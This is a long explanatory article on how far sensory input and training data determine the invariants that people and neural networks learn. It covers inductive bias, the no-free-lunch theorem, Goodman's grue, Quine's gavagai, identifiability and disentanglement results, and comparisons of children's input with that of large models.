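# How far sensory input determines the invariants that people and machines learn

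## What does it mean for experience to leave an invariant undetermined?

In the study of perception and learning, an invariant is a property or category that a learner treats as unchanged while its input varies. A cup sends a different pattern of light to the eye from every side, yet people see the same cup. English speakers turn a statement into a question by moving one particular auxiliary verb, however many others the sentence contains. In both cases the learner has determined which differences to ignore. Psychologists, linguists and computer scientists disagree about how much of this the input determines and how much the learner supplies. Researchers can study part of this question experimentally with artificial neural networks, because they can control everything a network receives and then test it on a new kind of input.

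Sensory input is the data a learner receives. For a person this is light, sound and speech, and for a machine it is images, video or text, although text is sensory only in a loose sense. A rule assigns an answer to every possible input, including inputs that have never occurred. Each rule comes with an invariant. Someone who sorts animals by outline, for example, treats colour as irrelevant, so outline is the invariant that stays the same when colour changes. Experience leaves an invariant undetermined when two or more rules fit all the input received so far but disagree about input still to come. This is usually called underdetermination.

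Training data are the examples from which a learner forms its rule. For a neural network, they are usually a fixed collection, such as a million photographs. The network is a program that turns an input, such as the brightness values of a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products and passes on a result. These weights are the network's parameters, and large networks have billions. Training changes the parameters in small steps to bring the outputs closer to a target.

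Sometimes people supply the training target by attaching a label, such as "cat", to each picture. In self-supervised learning, the network trains without labels. It predicts one part of the data from another, such as the next frame of a video from the frames before it, or learns to give matching outputs for two related views, such as two croppings of one photograph. A network trained this way represents a picture as internal numbers but does not classify it as a cat or an elephant. Researchers get that answer with a procedure called a readout, such as a small classifier that they fit to the internal numbers using some labelled pictures. Any finding about what a self-supervised network has learned therefore depends on both the network and the readout, and the labelled pictures used to fit the readout count as input too.

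### One image, many scenes

People often confuse two problems. One concerns a single moment of perception. An object of height *s* at distance *d* takes up an angle of 2 arctan(*s*/2*d*) at the eye, which depends only on the ratio of *s* to *d*. An object 1 metre tall at 10 metres and an object 2 metres tall at 20 metres both take up about 5.7 degrees, so an observer can't tell them apart from the angle alone.

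Size is not the only property that an image leaves undetermined. Cavanagh (2025) points out in *Unconscious Inference*, an encyclopedia article on vision, that a dark area in an image may be a shadow, a hole, dark hair or clothing. The visual system settles on an interpretation within roughly a tenth to a third of a second, before the viewer is aware of any choice. That interpretation need not agree with past experience. In Cavanagh's example, a blue rectangle covers the middle of what could be two horses, and the contours of back and belly line up on either side. Viewers see a single, absurdly long horse, though they have never seen one before, because their preference for continuous contours outweighs what they know about horses.

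The psychologist James J. Gibson rejected this way of describing perception. He held that a scene contains enough information to specify what is there, so the perceiver doesn't need inference. Cavanagh replies that a direct link from input to percept doesn't account well for images that people can see in two ways, and that the input rarely leaves only one interpretation. Gibson's view looks stronger for an observer who moves. If the observer in the size example walks 5 metres forward, the 1-metre object takes up 11.4 degrees and the 2-metre object only 7.6, so their images now differ in size. But the observer can use this difference to work out the true size only with some idea of how long the walk was, because doubling both the scene and the walk would leave the images unchanged.

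Other ambiguities remain however much the learner looks and walks around. In his 1878 lecture *The Facts of Perception*, Helmholtz observed that red light mixed with green-blue light produces the same sensation of white as yellow mixed with ultramarine, as do several other mixtures. The eye has only three basic colour sensations, and physically different lights can excite them equally, so looking again would not distinguish the two whites, though a prism would. The ear can distinguish comparable mixtures, which is why two different chords do not sound alike. Whether a difference in the world reaches the learner therefore depends on the sense organ.

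### One history, many rules

The other problem is what a learner should carry over from all the images it has seen to the next one. This problem would remain even if the learner read every image correctly.

Suppose that pictures of animals differ in just two cues, meaning features of the input on which a decision can be based. The cues are the animal's shape and its skin texture, and each can be a cat's or an elephant's, which gives four combinations. The training data contain two of them: cat-shaped animals with cat fur, labelled "cat", and elephant-shaped animals with elephant hide, labelled "elephant". Four rules fit these data perfectly.

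| Rule: answer "cat" if … | Cat shape, cat fur (in training) | Elephant shape, elephant hide (in training) | Cat shape, elephant hide (never shown) | Elephant shape, cat fur (never shown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the shape is a cat's | cat | elephant | cat | elephant |
| the texture is a cat's | cat | elephant | elephant | cat |
| both are a cat's | cat | elephant | elephant | elephant |
| either is a cat's | cat | elephant | cat | cat |

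These are the only four rules that fit. Four combinations with two possible labels each allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 rules, and each combination whose label the learner knows halves that number, so knowing two leaves 4. A million more pictures of ordinary cats and ordinary elephants would not rule out any of the four, because all four give the same labels for those pictures. One picture of a cat-shaped animal with elephant hide, labelled "cat", would leave two rules (shape, and either). Deciding between them would take a picture of the opposite mixture, an elephant-shaped animal with cat fur.

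The amount of data matters less than whether the data include cases where the rules that fit so far give different answers. If one training picture in a thousand mixed the cues, a learner with 100 pictures would have about a 90 per cent chance of having seen no mixed one, so its experience would probably leave the choice of rule open. With 5,000 pictures that chance falls below 1 per cent, so more data of the same kind can settle the choice. If the source never mixes the cues, more pictures from it will not help. The learner then needs a different source or another kind of information about the same animals, such as a film of a cat being born to a cat. The two situations are easy to confuse in practice because a learner that has seen no mixed pictures cannot tell whether they are rare or absent.

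Ordinary testing does not reveal the problem either, because all four rules score 100 per cent on held-back pictures from the same source. An out-of-distribution test uses input that differs systematically from the training data, so rules that agreed in training can disagree. Here that means showing the learner the mixed pictures. If shape is what makes something a cat, a learner that has settled on texture has found a shortcut, which is a rule that works on the training data using a cue that fails elsewhere. But the standard that makes texture wrong comes from the experimenter rather than the training data.

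The example also makes the learner's task look easier than it is, because it begins with the cues already picked out. A network instead receives pixels. Even a tiny image of 100 by 100 black or white pixels has 2 to the power of 10,000 possible patterns, and a network that can sort these into "cat shape" and "elephant shape" has already learned many invariants.

### Why a learner needs a bias

When several rules fit the examples, a learner needs some other basis for choosing among them, which machine learning researchers call inductive bias. In a 1995 survey, Gordon and desJardins quote the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the examples.

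Mitchell argued that a learner without any such basis could not generalise at all. Such a learner admits every possible rule and discards only those that contradict an example. When it sees a new kind of picture, each remaining rule that answers "cat" can be paired with one that answers "elephant" for that kind of picture and is the same everywhere else. Both fit the examples equally well because they differ only where there are no examples. The remaining rules therefore split exactly in half, as in the last two columns of the table, which each contain two answers of "cat" and two of "elephant". The learner can repeat the labels it has received but has no grounds for labelling new kinds of picture. A learner that does generalise must be favouring some rules over others. The no-free-lunch theorem of machine learning is a more general form of this point.

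"Bias" is a neutral term here. Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, treat a bias as a break in some symmetry that one might have expected, as with a coin that favours heads. On their account, any inference beyond the training data must favour some hypotheses over others, and whether that helps depends on which ones it favours. A preference for shape helps a learner if animals keep their shape while their coats change, but would hinder it if their shape changed while their fur stayed the same. Mitchell's argument establishes that there must be a preference, but not what it should be, whether it has to be inborn, or how strong it has to be.

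Bias may rank the rules, so that a learner tries shape before texture, or it may exclude some rules altogether, as when a learner works from outline drawings and has no access to texture. Cavanagh makes a related complaint that Bayesian accounts of vision weigh existing hypotheses by their prior probability and fit to the evidence, but do not explain where those hypotheses came from. For a learner with a long history, the preference may itself come from earlier input. A child who has learned that shape matters for cups may try shape first for animals. But the earlier learning also needed a preference, which still has to be explained.

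### Plato, Helmholtz, Goodman and Quine

Philosophers and physiologists worked on parts of this problem long before neural networks existed. In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates questions a boy with no schooling and leads him to correct answers in geometry. The linguist Noam Chomsky later gave the name "Plato's problem" to the general question of how people come to know so much from such limited experience. Its best-known modern form is the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument about grammar. Plato observed that knowledge can go beyond the evidence for it. How far it does so in a given case has to be measured, which the story of the boy doesn't do. Sceptics have also long noted how leading Socrates's questions are.

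The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz supplied a mechanism. He held that perception rests on "unconscious inferences", which *Unconscious Inferences* (Gigerenzer, 2012) calls smart bets. Cavanagh traces the idea to Ibn al-Haytham, who wrote on optics more than 800 years earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz* quotes one of Helmholtz's illustrations. If you touch a table with two fingers and feel a grain of sand under each, you suppose that there are two grains. If you press the fingers together with one grain between them, you may get the same sensations from the same two nerves, but you suppose that there is one grain. You judge differently because you know where your fingers are. Helmholtz thought that people learn such knowledge by moving about. In this early theory of learned invariants, they discover which properties of things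 stay the same when the things or they themselves move, and those properties are the spatial ones.

His opponent, the physiologist Ewald Hering, thought that people are born with a disposition to see a spatially ordered world, even if it takes some time after birth to mature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two agreed on the experimental results. They could hardly have settled the matter by studying adults, since both accounts predict the same adult perception. Testing between them requires a learner whose early input is known or controlled.

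Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher, showed in the 1950s that even plentiful, perfectly uniform evidence can fit more than one generalization. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future time *t*, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that these observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, yet the first emerald examined after *t* should be green under one hypothesis and blue under the other. If it is green, that refutes this version of the grue hypothesis but not the versions with a later date, so examining more emeralds never rules out every version.

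Goodman argued that "grue" seems artificial, with a date hidden in its definition, only because we start from the words "green" and "blue". Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise, so to them "green" would be the word with a date in its definition. The form of two hypotheses therefore cannot show which one to extend to new cases. Goodman thought that people favour "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that they have used it in far more past predictions. This is plausible for adult speakers, but it cannot fully explain how a newborn or an untrained network generalises, since neither has past predictions to draw on.

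A lesser-known example of Goodman's is closer to the case of the cats and elephants. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had tried to recover qualities such as colours using only facts about which experiences resemble each other. His method grouped together experiences that all resemble one another. Goodman pointed out that if green appears only together with black, the method finds black and misses green. He called this the difficulty of "constant companionship".

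W. V. Quine, also an American philosopher, took the problem further in 1960. He imagined a linguist studying an unknown language who hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and writes down "rabbit". The word might equally apply to undetached parts of rabbits, or to brief stages in a rabbit's life. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of one. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but would first have to translate "same", and each rival translation can be made to fit the speaker's answer by translating "same" differently. Quine concluded, in the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, that "it can never be settled" which object a speaker means.

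This claim is more radical than the others, and many philosophers resist it. The rules in the cat example give different answers for a picture that somebody could make, and green and grue differ on an emerald that somebody could dig up. But Quine's rival translations match in every situation that could prompt the speaker to agree or disagree, so no out-of-distribution test would separate them. "Gavagai" is therefore not a case of underdetermination as defined above, which requires rules to give different answers for some future input. It shows the limit of experiments on behaviour, which can reveal which inputs a learner treats alike but not what, if anything, the learner takes those inputs to be.

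## What can be proved about the invariants that data can fix?

Mitchell's argument shows that a learner needs some inductive bias. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no single bias is best whatever the world is like. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared learning algorithms by their errors on inputs outside the training data. Loosely speaking, he showed that for any two algorithms A and B, A does better than B on as many possible true rules as B does better than A.

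The example of the cats and elephants shows why. The training pictures leave out two combinations, a cat shape in elephant hide and an elephant shape in cat fur, and there are four ways to label them. Each column of the table is one labelling that could be true, with the label for the cat shape first. Each entry is the number of unseen combinations, out of two, that a rule labels correctly.

| Rule: answer "cat" if … | Truth: cat, elephant | Truth: elephant, cat | Truth: elephant, elephant | Truth: cat, cat | Average |
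|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the shape is a cat's | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the texture is a cat's | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both are a cat's | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| either is a cat's | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Averaged over all possible truths, every rule gets one of the two unseen combinations right. The proportion would still be half with more unseen combinations, because half of the possible truths label any given combination "cat". A cleverer way of choosing the rule doesn't help either. Practitioners often use cross-validation, which means holding back some of the training data and keeping whichever algorithm does best on it. Wolpert showed that "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the algorithm that does worst, is just as good when averaged over all truths.

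### The world is not a uniform draw

This average gives every labelling equal weight, and almost all labellings are noise. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that someone who weighted all sequences equally would have to treat 0 and 1 as equally likely to come next, even after a million 1s in a row. They argue that real problems come from a tiny, orderly fraction of the possible problems. They measure order by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in some fixed language that outputs the data.

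Order in this sense is rare because there are few short programs. At most a fraction 2^(1−*k*) of all strings of a given length can be shortened by *k* bits or more, so fewer than one string in 10^29 can be shortened by 100 bits. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, including the program that unpacks it. The same data compressed to 837 megabytes after being shuffled at random, so most of the saving came from structure in the text. If the reviews had been drawn uniformly at random, the chance of compressing them to 393 megabytes would be less than one in 10 to the power of a billion.

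A trained network can also help compress labels. If the network gives the correct label a probability *p*, recording that label takes about −log₂ *p* bits. Without a network, 10,000 evenly balanced "cat" or "elephant" labels take 10,000 bits. With a network that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, they take about 1,520 bits plus the length of the network's description. Goldblum and colleagues saved bits this way on most of the tables of data they tried and on two standard collections of small photographs. They also proved that if the labels are random, no network of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing once the data set is large enough.

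They then gave image-recognition networks a task they were not designed for. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turned each column into a pixel, and trained convolutional networks, which look for local patterns in images, to predict the labels. The networks did well even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. Goldblum and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to a simplicity bias, which they also found in language models, even untrained ones.

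Their explanation uses a bound on how far a rule's error rate on new data can exceed its error rate on the training data. If a rule can be described in *K* bits and is trained on *n* examples, the excess is at most √((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2*n*)), with probability at least 1 − δ. For a rule of 1,000 bits trained on 50,000 examples, the error rate on new data will, with at least 99 per cent probability, be at most about 8 percentage points higher than on the training data.

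This is a good answer to the claim that no learner can be better than another in practice, but it doesn't help to choose between shape and texture, because the bound concerns new examples from the same source, where all four rules are perfect. It is also unclear which of the four is simplest, because that depends on the programming language used to describe them. A language with a built-in test for texture makes the texture rule short, and one with a built-in test for outlines favours the shape rule. Changing the language alters description lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, which is negligible for a collection of reviews but can easily exceed the difference between two short rules. The choice of programming language therefore raises Goodman's problem with "green" and "grue" again.

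Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, answer Wolpert differently. They object that the theorems treat an algorithm as taking only data and returning a rule, so any bias must be built into the algorithm. Many standard algorithms also take a model as input, such as a set of candidate rules that the user chooses for the application, and can be judged by how well they do relative to that model. Judging algorithms this way explains why some deserve more trust than others, though the user still has to justify the model.

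### Different causes, the same data

A picture of an animal with the shape of one species and the texture of another would settle the choice between shape and texture. But when a learner without labels tries to recover the hidden causes of its input, such as the size and colour of the things in a picture, some questions remain open even with unlimited data of every kind the source can produce.

The relevant property is identifiability. In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) define a statistical model as identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different distributions of data. Their counterexample is a computer that simulates a coin toss by drawing a number from a normal distribution and reporting heads if the number is zero or more. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, about 84 per cent of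 tosses are heads. A mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 give the same percentage, because it depends only on the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation, so no number of tosses can distinguish the two settings.

The same thing can happen to invariants. Suppose a program draws coloured discs from two hidden causes, size and hue. Both are independent standard normal variables, meaning that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 and neither carries information about the other. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees and define two new variables:

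*A* = (size + hue)/√2 and *B* = (hue − size)/√2.

*A* and *B* each have a variance of ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance, which measures how far they vary together, is ½(1 − 1) = 0. For variables that are jointly normal, zero covariance implies independence, so *A* and *B* are also two independent standard normal variables. Another program could start from *A* and *B*, calculate size as (*A* − *B*)/√2 and hue as (*A* + *B*)/√2, and draw the same disc. Any given picture would appear as often from one program as from the other.

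But they imply different invariants. A disc with size +1 and hue −1 has *A* = 0, and so does a disc with size −1 and hue +1. A learner that sorts discs by *A* puts these two together, although they differ in both size and hue. Being a mixture doesn't make *A* more artificial than size, because size is just as much a mixture of *A* and *B*.

Normal distributions make this particularly easy because their joint density is circular, so it looks the same after any rotation. If size and hue are instead each spread evenly between two limits, their possible combinations fill a square. The square becomes a diamond along the rotated axes, where the highest value of *A* allows only one value of *B*. *A* and *B* are therefore no longer independent, and the learner can reject them. Independent component analysis (ICA) relies on this to separate signals that have been added together. If the data are weighted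 sums of independent causes that aren't normal, ICA recovers the causes up to their order, sign and scale.

Images are not weighted sums of their causes, however, and if the mixing can take any smooth, invertible form, independence is too weak a test to identify the causes. A 1952 construction by the mathematician Georges Darmois shows why. Suppose each person's weight is replaced by its percentile among people of the same height. The percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so they are independent of height, but height and percentile together still determine weight. Keeping weight and replacing height, or starting from some combination of the two, gives a different pair of independent "causes" for the same data. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that there are always infinitely many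 solutions if nothing restricts the mixing.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a related theorem about disentanglement, the aim of having each variable inside a network follow a single cause. Any two or more independent causes can be transformed, invertibly and in infinitely many ways, into new variables that have the same joint distribution but each depend on all the original causes. A representation that disentangles the original causes must therefore entangle the new variables, and no one can tell from unlabelled data which set is real. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) contrasts this with learning from labels, where even a simple method like copying the labels of the nearest examples works given infinite data.

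The theorem covers arbitrary causes, but real causes may have some structure that a suitable bias could exploit. Locatello and colleagues tested whether existing methods had such a bias by training more than 12,000 networks, using six methods on seven sets of pictures with known causes. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the method, and the researchers could not pick out the good networks without the true causes. This is evidence against those six methods, but a method with a different bias might do better.

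### What time, paired views and interventions add

Results that restore identifiability rely on additional information about how the pictures relate to one another, such as the order of frames in a film of the discs. Suppose size has a correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next and hue has a correlation of only 0.1, while size in one frame still carries no information about hue in the next. The covariance between *A* in one frame and *B* in the next is then ½(0.1 − 0.9) = −0.4. The learner can therefore reject *A* and *B*, which look independent only when the order of the frames is ignored. If size and hue had the same correlation over time, this covariance would be zero and the ambiguity would remain.

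Hyvärinen and colleagues review theorems that extend this to nonlinear mixing. The theorems require the causes to be independent of each other at all time lags, and either to have different patterns of correlation over time or to depend on their own past in a sufficiently strong and non-Gaussian way. The learner then recovers each cause, though possibly on a stretched or reversed scale, and cannot tell which cause is which. For instance, it might recover size on an uneven scale that runs from large to small. These results offer one possible reason why newborn chicks need smoothly moving objects to learn to recognise things.

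Changes in how much the causes vary can help in a similar way. If the variance of size rises to 4 during one stretch of the film while that of hue stays at 1, the covariance of *A* and *B* in that stretch is ½(1 − 4) = −1.5. The corresponding theorem requires enough stretches with sufficiently different distributions, and the learner must know where each begins and ends. This method can leave more ambiguity than the one based on correlations over time. In the simplest models the learner recovers only the square of each cause, so it cannot distinguish an unusually large disc from an equally unusually small one.

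Two views of one scene provide another kind of information. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) studies self-supervised networks trained to give matching outputs for two altered copies of a picture, while spreading the outputs for different pictures as widely as possible. The paper calls whatever stays the same within every pair "content" and whatever may change "style". Matching the outputs removes style, because an output that depended on style would differ within some pairs. Spreading the outputs preserves content, because discarding part of it would make them less spread out.

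With unlimited data and perfect training, the network's output provably contains all the information about content and none that comes from style alone. The proof assumes that content never changes within a pair, that every aspect of style sometimes changes, that all combinations of content and style can occur, and that each picture determines the content and style that produced it. It also assumes that the output has as many dimensions as the content. The network may not separate the parts of content from one another. If shape and size are both content, its output variables may mix the two in any invertible way.

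The theorem also implies that whoever chooses how the copies are altered chooses the invariant. Shape is content if the alterations change an animal's fur and keep its outline, but texture is content if they distort the outline and keep the fur. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore suggest that choosing the alterations is a weak form of supervision.

In the paper's experiments with rendered objects from seven classes, it was hard to make an alteration change only what was intended. When a network was trained on small crops, a readout could predict the background colour perfectly from its output (a score of 1.00), but the score for the object's class was 0.14, about chance. Adding colour distortion raised the class score to 1.00 and reduced the background colour score to 0.02. Changing the objects' positions directly in the rendering program, without cropping, also gave a class score of 1.00.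 Cropping evidently does more to a picture than move the object, whereas the theorem assumes a clean division between what changes and what stays the same.

Intervening, which means changing one cause while leaving the others alone, tests the rival causes more directly. Take two standard normal variables, *x* and *y*, with a correlation of 0.8. Observations alone fit "*x* causes *y*" and "*y* causes *x*" equally well. But if an experimenter sets *x* to 2, the average of *y* rises to 1.6 if *x* is the cause and stays at 0 if *y* is. With the discs, increasing size by one unit while holding hue fixed raises *A* by 0.71 and lowers *B* by 0.71. A learner that knows each intervention affects a single cause can reject *A* and *B*, provided that interventions reach every cause. It still doesn't know the causes' names or natural scales. If every intervention changed size and hue by equal amounts,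 the same reasoning would lead it to accept *A* as a single cause.

Hyvärinen and colleagues also describe a method for cases where the learner isn't told which variable an intervention affected. The learner has data from several known environments, which may differ because of interventions. If the law that connects cause and effect stays the same across environments while the outside disturbances vary enough, the learner can recover the direction of causation, even when the law is nonlinear. It can recover the disturbances only up to a rescaling.

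### Results for large predictive models

Researchers have recently studied whether any of this holds for large networks that learn by prediction. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, distinguish two properties that earlier work often treated as one. Statistical identifiability means that every successful training run ends with the same representation, up to a simple transformation. Structural identifiability means that this representation also matches the true causes. For example, two networks trained on ordinary cats and elephants could both learn the same representation, based on texture, that leaves out shape.

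For language models that predict the next word or word fragment, theory gives the weaker guarantee of agreement between runs. If two such models assign the same probabilities to every continuation of every text, then under mild conditions the internal numbers just before their outputs are the same up to a linear transformation. Nelson and colleagues showed that this also holds approximately for earlier layers, provided the later layers don't stretch or squeeze distances much. They also compared two separately trained copies of the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, an open language model. After the best linear transformation, the average mismatch was 13 per cent of the width of the representation, compared with 22 per cent when they only reordered the variables.

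The theorem requires the models' predictions to be identical, which real training never achieves. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) gives an example of two models whose predictions are almost the same by the usual measure but whose representations are very different. So the theorem doesn't guarantee the match between the Pythia models, which is an experimental finding.

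Recovering the true causes takes stronger assumptions. Nelson and colleagues study autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. They prove that an autoencoder followed by linear independent component analysis (ICA) approximately recovers the causes, up to order and sign, if the causes are independent and not normally distributed, the reconstruction is perfect, and neither the world nor the network distorts distances much. A white square moving across a black background meets the condition on distances because each small step changes the same number of pixels.

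They also tried the method on real data, using microscope images of cells, where differences between batches can hide the effect of switching off a gene. They trained classifiers on some batches and tested them out of distribution, on other batches. For all six genes, processing the representation with ICA improved the score modestly, by between 0.01 and 0.07 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

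Other results concern networks that predict their own internal representation of a related view or a later frame, instead of pixels. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves that one such method, LeJEPA, recovers independent, normally distributed causes up to a rotation, and that the guarantee weakens gradually if training is imperfect. Size and hue differ from *A* and *B* by such a rotation. *DSReg* (2026) notes that this mixing can deprive the user of the separate variables needed for precise control even when it doesn't harm predictions, and claims a method that leaves only the variables' order and signs undetermined. For video, *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) gives a theorem in which the learned variables match the hidden state up to an arbitrary invertible transformation. One part of the state is recovered more precisely, up to shifts and linear mixing, but only with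 an additional training objective that aligns that part.

Real data may break several of these assumptions. Many of the theorems require the causes to be independent, but an animal's shape and texture are correlated. In the cat and elephant pictures, two of the four combinations never occur, which also violates von Kügelgen and colleagues' weaker requirement that all combinations be possible. Most of the theorems also require the input to determine its causes. A single photograph doesn't determine them if size and distance can compensate for each other, or if a cup hides its own handle. Researchers can check such conditions in rendered scenes, where they set the causes themselves, but usually not in photographs, because they would need to know the causes already.

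## How much do people receive through the senses, and what do they bring to it?

Many theorems about identifiability assume unlimited data, but a child has only a few years' worth. A child who is awake for 11 hours a day has about 16,000 waking hours by the fourth birthday (11 × 365 × 4), or 58 million seconds. What a child can learn in that time depends on how much sensory input arrives each second and on what the child brings to it.

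### Four years of light and speech

The eye receives far more information than it passes on. *The restless brain* estimates that about 10^10 bits per second reach the retina, about 10^6 leave through the optic nerves, which have roughly a million fibres each, and 10^4 reach the input layer of the visual cortex. Recordings from the retinal cells whose fibres form the optic nerve suggest a higher rate for the nerve. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* gives averages of 13 and 21 bits per second for two groups of guinea pig cells, though only 2 to 3 for rabbit cells responding to flashes. The computer scientist Yann LeCun assumes 10 bytes, or 80 bits, per fibre per second in a calculation recorded by Le (2025) in *Model Distillation*.

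Multiplying each rate by 58 million seconds gives the totals below. A terabyte is 10^12 bytes.

| Where the information is counted | Bits per second | Total by age four |
|---|---|---|
| Light at the retina | 10^10 | 72,000 terabytes |
| Two million nerve fibres at LeCun's rate | 1.6 × 10^8 | 1,150 terabytes |
| Two million nerve fibres at guinea pig rates | 2.6 to 4.2 × 10^7 | 190 to 300 terabytes |
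| Optic nerves, according to *The restless brain* | 10^6 | 7 terabytes |
| Input layer of the visual cortex | 10^4 | 0.07 terabytes |

The highest and lowest totals differ by a factor of a million. LeCun uses his figure to argue that text provides too little information for learning how the world works, since a four-year-old has seen about 50 times as much data as the largest language models were trained on. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports another version of the comparison, in which the child's visual input and all the text on the internet are about equal, at 10^14 bytes each. Changing the assumed input rate and the comparison text can therefore remove the child's advantage.

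Estimates of how much speech children hear vary less. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) uses a million words a month as a soft upper bound and 100,000 as a lower bound for children who hear little language, which gives 6 to 60 million words by age five. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites two other estimates, of 15 to 55 million and 10 to 35 million. At six bytes a word, a transcript of Frank's range would take up only 36 to 360 megabytes, but it would leave out tone of voice and everything the speaker was pointing at.

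The next table compares this with some neural networks whose developers have published figures. A token is a word or part of a word, on average about three-quarters of one. The brain's nearest equivalent of a parameter is a synapse, a connection between two nerve cells whose strength can change.

| Learner | Synapses or parameters | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Child | about 100 trillion | 16,000 waking hours by age four; 6 to 60 million words by age five |
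| GPT-3 (2020), text | 175 billion | about 500 billion tokens |
| Llama 3.1 (2024), text | 405 billion | about 15 trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024), text | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion tokens |
| DINOv3 (2025), photographs | 7 billion | 1.7 billion images |
| V-JEPA 2 (2025), video | about 1 billion | over 1 million hours |

Frank noted that many companies keep the size of their training sets secret, and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave neither a parameter count nor the amount of training data. Among the models in the table, Llama 3.1 trained on roughly 11 trillion words, between 190,000 and 1.9 million times as many as a five-year-old has heard. V-JEPA 2 trained on about 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake.

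The number of bytes or hours of input doesn't measure how much useful evidence it contains. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, which LeCun counts as an advantage for self-supervised learning. But as in the example of the cats and elephants, more input helps a learner choose a rule only if the remaining rules disagree about some of it. The 27-byte sentence "a shaved cat is still a cat" bears directly on the choice between shape and texture, while a year of watching furry cats does not. Text is also written by people who have already sorted the world into categories, so a language model receives many of their invariants ready-made.

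Yang and colleagues point out that blind children learn language too, which is a further difficulty for LeCun's comparison. Learning language therefore can't require terabytes of visual input, whatever that input contributes to other kinds of knowledge. Frank suggests that knowledge or constraints present from the start, the other senses, and conversations in which the child takes part may each help explain why children need so few words. He adds that some of the apparent gap may come from giving children simpler, more supportive tests.

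### Hinton's argument from synapses and seconds

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, used a similar calculation to argue that people must learn mostly without labels. In a 2014 question-and-answer session reproduced in *Geoffrey Hinton AMA* (2016), he put the number of synapses at 10^14 and the length of a life at 10^9 seconds (about 32 years), which leaves 100,000 synapses to set for every second of life. An 80-year life would be 2.5 times as long, but that hardly affects the argument.

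If experience sets them, it has to supply constraints at about that rate, and labels supply far fewer. A parent who named one of 1,000 equally likely objects every second, day and night, would supply only about 10 bits per second (log₂ 1,000). Hinton concluded that only perceptual input, including the sense of the body's own position and movement, could provide enough.

This is a strong argument against labels as the main source of learning, but weaker evidence that perception fixes the synapses. In the first table, the rates for the optic nerves exceed 100,000 bits per second, but the rate for the input layer of the visual cortex is only a tenth of that, even before allowing for redundancy. A learner also does not need as many constraints as parameters. Hinton himself described a counterexample in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022). He counted each fixation, a brief pause of the eyes on one spot,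 as a training example. A person makes at most 10 billion fixations in a lifetime, so the brain has at least 10,000 synapses for each one. He then trained a network with about the same ratio, using about half a billion parameters for 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits, and it still recognised new digits. His explanation was that the network soon makes no errors on the training pictures and then stops changing.

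The number of parameters is also a poor guide to whether the data determine an invariant. Many settings of the synapses can produce the same behaviour, so data may determine the rule without determining the settings. Data can also fail to determine the rule for a learner with very few parameters. Even if a learner has only two adjustable weights, one for shape and one for texture, ordinary cats and elephants don't determine which cue it will rely on, because either cue is enough to tell them apart.

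Hinton later drew a different conclusion from the number of synapses. In an interview excerpted by Digital Scholarship, he said that the biggest chatbots have only about a trillion connections, yet know far more than a person with 100 trillion. To him, this suggests that they have a better way of getting knowledge into their connections. But they were also trained on vastly more text than a person reads, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning method.

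A synapse is a noisy living structure, whereas a parameter is a number that a computer stores and reuses exactly. A convolutional network can apply one set of nine weights at each of 10,000 positions in an image. A brain that used separate synapses at each position would need 90,000 of them to do the same.

### Zador's argument from the genome

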